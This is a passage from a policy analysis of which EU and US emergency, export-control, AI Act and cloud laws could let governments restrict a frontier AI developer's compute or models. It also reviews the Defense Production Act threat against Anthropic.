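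| Dual-use export control | Goods with sensitive uses | Mainly national authorities | Exporters | Yes, exports from the EU | Only listed items leaving the EU |
| AI Act | Breach of the rules on models, or a systemic risk | Commission | Model providers | Yes, supply on the EU market | Models |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposal) | No crisis trigger in the Commission's overview | Governments, for risk assessments | Mainly public authorities | Some public purchases | Data-centre construction and public cloud use |
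| US Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | President | Companies under US jurisdiction | Yes, through allocation | Probably both |

### A general law for emergencies

The EU adopted the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (IMERA) in 2024 in response to the trade barriers that EU governments put up against one another during the COVID-19 pandemic. The emergency law has applied since 29 May 2026. It covers goods and services across the economy, but Article 2 excludes semiconductors.

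Article 2 of IMERA excludes semiconductors, using the Chips Act's definition, which includes any component made of patterned layers of semiconducting, insulating and conducting materials. Accelerators and memory chips fit this definition. A finished server contains such components but is not one itself, so IMERA probably covers servers, which the Commission cannot order under the Chips Act. Article 2 also excludes electricity, so officials could not use IMERA to redirect a data centre's power supply.

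The exclusions do not mention cloud or data-centre services, so the Council could list these services as "crisis-relevant services" if they were indispensable to vital parts of society or the economy and essential for responding to the crisis.

The crisis must be an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains in the single market. Recital 7 gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example. Suppose an AI model's attack cuts off cloud services to hospitals and banks in several countries. Even if chips were plentiful, the Council could act on a Commission proposal to activate the emergency mode for up to six months and list cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service.

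A model that is still in training and has harmed nobody would not meet this test. The government might try IMERA's earlier stage, the vigilance mode, which covers a threat that could become an emergency within six months. That stage allows monitoring and joint purchasing, but companies do not have to answer the authorities' questions.

The powers are weak even in a full emergency. The Commission may send a company a "priority-rated request" for goods, but it must state that the company is free to refuse. It can fine a company up to €100,000, but only if the company accepts and then fails to deliver. A company that accepts gets protection from some contractual claims and a price that reflects the profit it gives up on other orders. A server maker might accept a request to supply hospitals, which could delay an AI company's servers.

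Priority requests do not cover services. The Commission can recommend that governments share services or expand capacity, and it can buy services for them. Governments that buy jointly with the Commission may also rent or lease capacity. A cloud company could refuse, but if governments rented thousands of its servers to restore hospital records, less computing time would be left for AI developers.

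The Commission would learn little about AI projects through IMERA. It must first ask companies to provide information voluntarily, and can then issue a formal decision that gives them up to 20 working days to reply or explain why they cannot. IMERA sets no fine for companies that do not respond. For services, the Commission may ask about disruptions and shortages, but its questions would not extend to the names of customers or the models they train.

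IMERA also restricts governments. Under Article 21, a member state may not respond to an emergency by banning exports of crisis-relevant goods or services to another member state. If the Council had listed servers, the worried government could not simply stop a local manufacturer from shipping them to the AI company's site in a neighbouring country. It could argue that the ban protects national security, which IMERA leaves to the member states, but might have to defend that argument in court.

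### Stopping goods at the border

EU export rules let the Commission block a delivery, which it cannot do under the Chips Act. Exports are unrestricted in principle, but *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015) provides that the Commission may require an authorisation for exports of a product to prevent or relieve a critical shortage of essential products. This requires neither a Council vote nor a semiconductor crisis stage.

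The procedure is much faster than activating the crisis stage. If a member state asks for a measure, the Commission must decide within five working days. The measure takes effect immediately but lapses after six weeks unless the Commission adopts a longer one, which requires consulting a committee of national officials. The Commission does not have to wait for the European Semiconductor Board's opinion.

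The Commission used this regulation during the pandemic for protective equipment in March 2020 and for vaccines in January 2021. Under the vaccine measure, Italy stopped a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia in March 2021. A similar measure for chips could stop a plant in Dresden from sending power chips to a server maker in Texas.

Such measures apply only to goods leaving the EU, and they cannot stop goods already on their way to the border. If the Commission sets export quotas, it must take existing contracts into account.

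Export control of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, is closer to the government's real concern because it deals with security instead of shortages. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, exporters need a licence from national authorities for items on a common EU list. A government can also add its own controls on grounds of public security. The Netherlands has done this since 2023 for some of ASML's lithography machines, so it can withhold them from chip factories that might supply an AI project abroad.

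Only a small group of especially sensitive items needs a licence to move between EU member states, so a project in Portugal can receive servers from Czechia without one. EU export controls also do not apply to imported accelerators.

Export control could matter if the company tried to escape European rules by moving its 50,000 installed accelerators abroad. If the accelerators were on the control list, the national authority could refuse an export licence, and the company would have to keep them in the EU, where it could still use them to train the model.

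### Taking a model off the market

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers the model itself. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

The company in the running example would pass that threshold within days. Its 50,000 installed accelerators are roughly equal to 127,000 H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the calculation is:

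10²⁵ ÷ (127,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 197,000 seconds, or a little over two days

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

If a provider breaks these rules, or a model raises serious concerns, the Commission can act without a Council vote. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk, and a national authority can ask it to use its powers. The Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93 it may then request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

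Refusing such a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, a thousand times the highest fine for a poor answer to an information request under the Chips Act.

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

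These powers centre on the EU market, and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on that market. The company could therefore comply with a request to withdraw its current model and keep training the next one on the same machines. It could also release the new model only outside the EU, or use it only internally.

The limits of the exemption for development are unclear. A provider may have to notify the Commission while it is still training a model, and it can hardly reduce the model's risks if it waits until release to start. The Commission could therefore argue that some duties begin during training. But Article 93 does not mention halting a training run or giving up computing capacity, and a court would probably want clearer wording before allowing the Commission to order either.

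How much the AI Act helps therefore depends on what the government fears. If terrorists might use a commercial service to design a biological weapon, withdrawing the model from the market addresses much of the danger within the EU. Withdrawal comes too late if the fear is that thieves might steal the model or the company itself might misuse it, because that danger exists before any release. It also comes too late for a model that people can download, since the provider cannot retrieve the copies.

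### Data centres in the Cloud and AI Development Act

The Cloud and AI Development Act, the law most directly concerned with data centres, is still a proposal. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026 together with Chips Act 2.0, mainly to get more data centres built and to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

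The Commission's overview describes research funding, simpler rules for building data centres, graded "sovereignty" levels for cloud services, and new criteria for public buyers. It mentions no power to take over a data centre in a crisis, shut it down or give its capacity to another user.

The proposal mentions crises only as something to prepare for. Article 29 would require governments to assess which public services need a cloud provider with stronger protection against foreign interference. The Commission expects this to cover the services that support emergency management, civil protection and disaster response. For example, a ministry might have to move its emergency-call system to a provider with a higher sovereignty level. The old provider would lose a customer but keep its machines.

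The company in the example would more likely gain than lose from this law. It could build its next site faster and might receive support if the site counted as a strategic project. The research programme also lists frontier AI among the technologies it should advance.

Parliament and the Council could still add a crisis power over computing time to the proposal, which already deals with cloud companies and so would be a more natural place for it than the Chips Act. They would have to decide who could lose capacity, on what evidence, and who would pay compensation.

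### How the United States ranks orders

The best-known system of priority orders, the US Defense Production Act, is much broader than the EU's. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. The president can use it to put orders for national defence ahead of all others, and the US defines national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Under the regulations, an official order carries one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated commercial orders, and a DX order, which the government reserves for its most urgent programmes, also goes ahead of DO orders. A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it buys the parts needed to fill it. If the Pentagon placed a DO order for servers, the server maker would place DO orders for accelerators and memory, which those suppliers would also have to put ahead of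 unrated orders. An order under Article 26 of the Chips Act binds only the producer that receives it.

An order under the US Defense Production Act can bind a company that has not applied for a special status or taken a subsidy. The company can reject the order in some cases, for example if it does not supply the item or the buyer will not accept its normal terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these and other grounds for rejection. Noncompliance can bring criminal penalties.

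The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Under the regulations, an allocation order can reserve capacity, cap the amount available for a particular use, or prohibit a use. A data centre plausibly counts as a facility, and cloud computing as a service. On paper, the president could therefore order a cloud company to transfer an AI project's computing time to the military. No EU institution can do this under the laws described here.

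Courts have hardly tested this power. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used it since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminium and copper. During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act's broader powers to direct medical supplies to domestic needs. The president must still find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general civilian distribution. That condition refers to materials, so it would apply more clearly to a rationing scheme for chips than to an order about computing time.

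### From reporting rules to threats

The US government first applied the Defense Production Act to AI to obtain information. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required AI developers to report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. A government worried about AI would want similar information, but the Commission cannot request it under the Chips Act.

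In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the AI company Anthropic with the stronger powers of the US Defense Production Act. Anthropic did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that unless the company gave the military unrestricted access, the Pentagon would either cut ties and label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make it tailor the model to the military's needs. When the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

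Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the government might have made. Supplying Claude without the contractual limits could count as selling an existing product on new terms, which the allocation power might cover. Retraining Claude to remove its built-in safeguards looks more like making a new product, and the Act does not clearly allow the government to compel that. He thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government on the first demand, though neither side was certain to win. He added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

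Nvidia may have faced a similar threat in November 2026. According to the *Washington Post*, Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board before the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, 2026). The president cannot use the Act to choose a company's managers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. But an unnamed official said the government could force Nvidia to move production towards military projects, which would cost it profits.

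In the Anthropic case, the US government wanted the military to use AI more and the company to drop limits that the company considered necessary for safety. This matters for Europeans who want a power as broad as the American one, because an official who can order a cloud company to cut off a reckless developer might also be able to order a cautious developer to remove its safeguards. The Chips Act's narrow conditions limit what a government can do about a reckless developer, but they also protect companies from this kind of pressure.

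The US Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, it ran only through September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, the Trump administration was again planning to use it in October, this time to increase fuel production. This suggests that Congress had extended at least part of the Act.

An American order could also affect data centres in Europe, because US companies own or rent much of the capacity there. If Washington ordered Microsoft to reserve computing time for the military, Microsoft might free up machines at Sines. The extent of the president's power over facilities abroad is uncertain, but a company with its headquarters and most of its assets in the United States would find it hard to refuse. The European Commission cites disruption by "unilateral decisions" in non-EU countries as a reason for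 its cloud proposal. The Chips Act's duty to report foreign priority orders would not help much, since it applies to semiconductor companies.

### The gap that remains

Each instrument fills a different gap in the Chips Act. IMERA covers finished servers and cloud services in emergencies unrelated to chips, although companies can refuse its priority requests. Export controls can withhold goods from buyers abroad, and the AI Act can keep a model off the EU market. The Cloud and AI Development Act would make public services less dependent on foreign cloud companies before a crisis begins. The Defense Production Act combines commands and prohibitions, but only the US government can use it.

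None of the other emergency powers clearly lets an EU institution stop a company in the EU from training an unreleased model on accelerators it already has, or reassign those accelerators to someone else. A member state may have a national law that goes further, as the Netherlands did in the Nexperia dispute. Such a law would apply only in that state, so the company could try to continue its work in another EU country.
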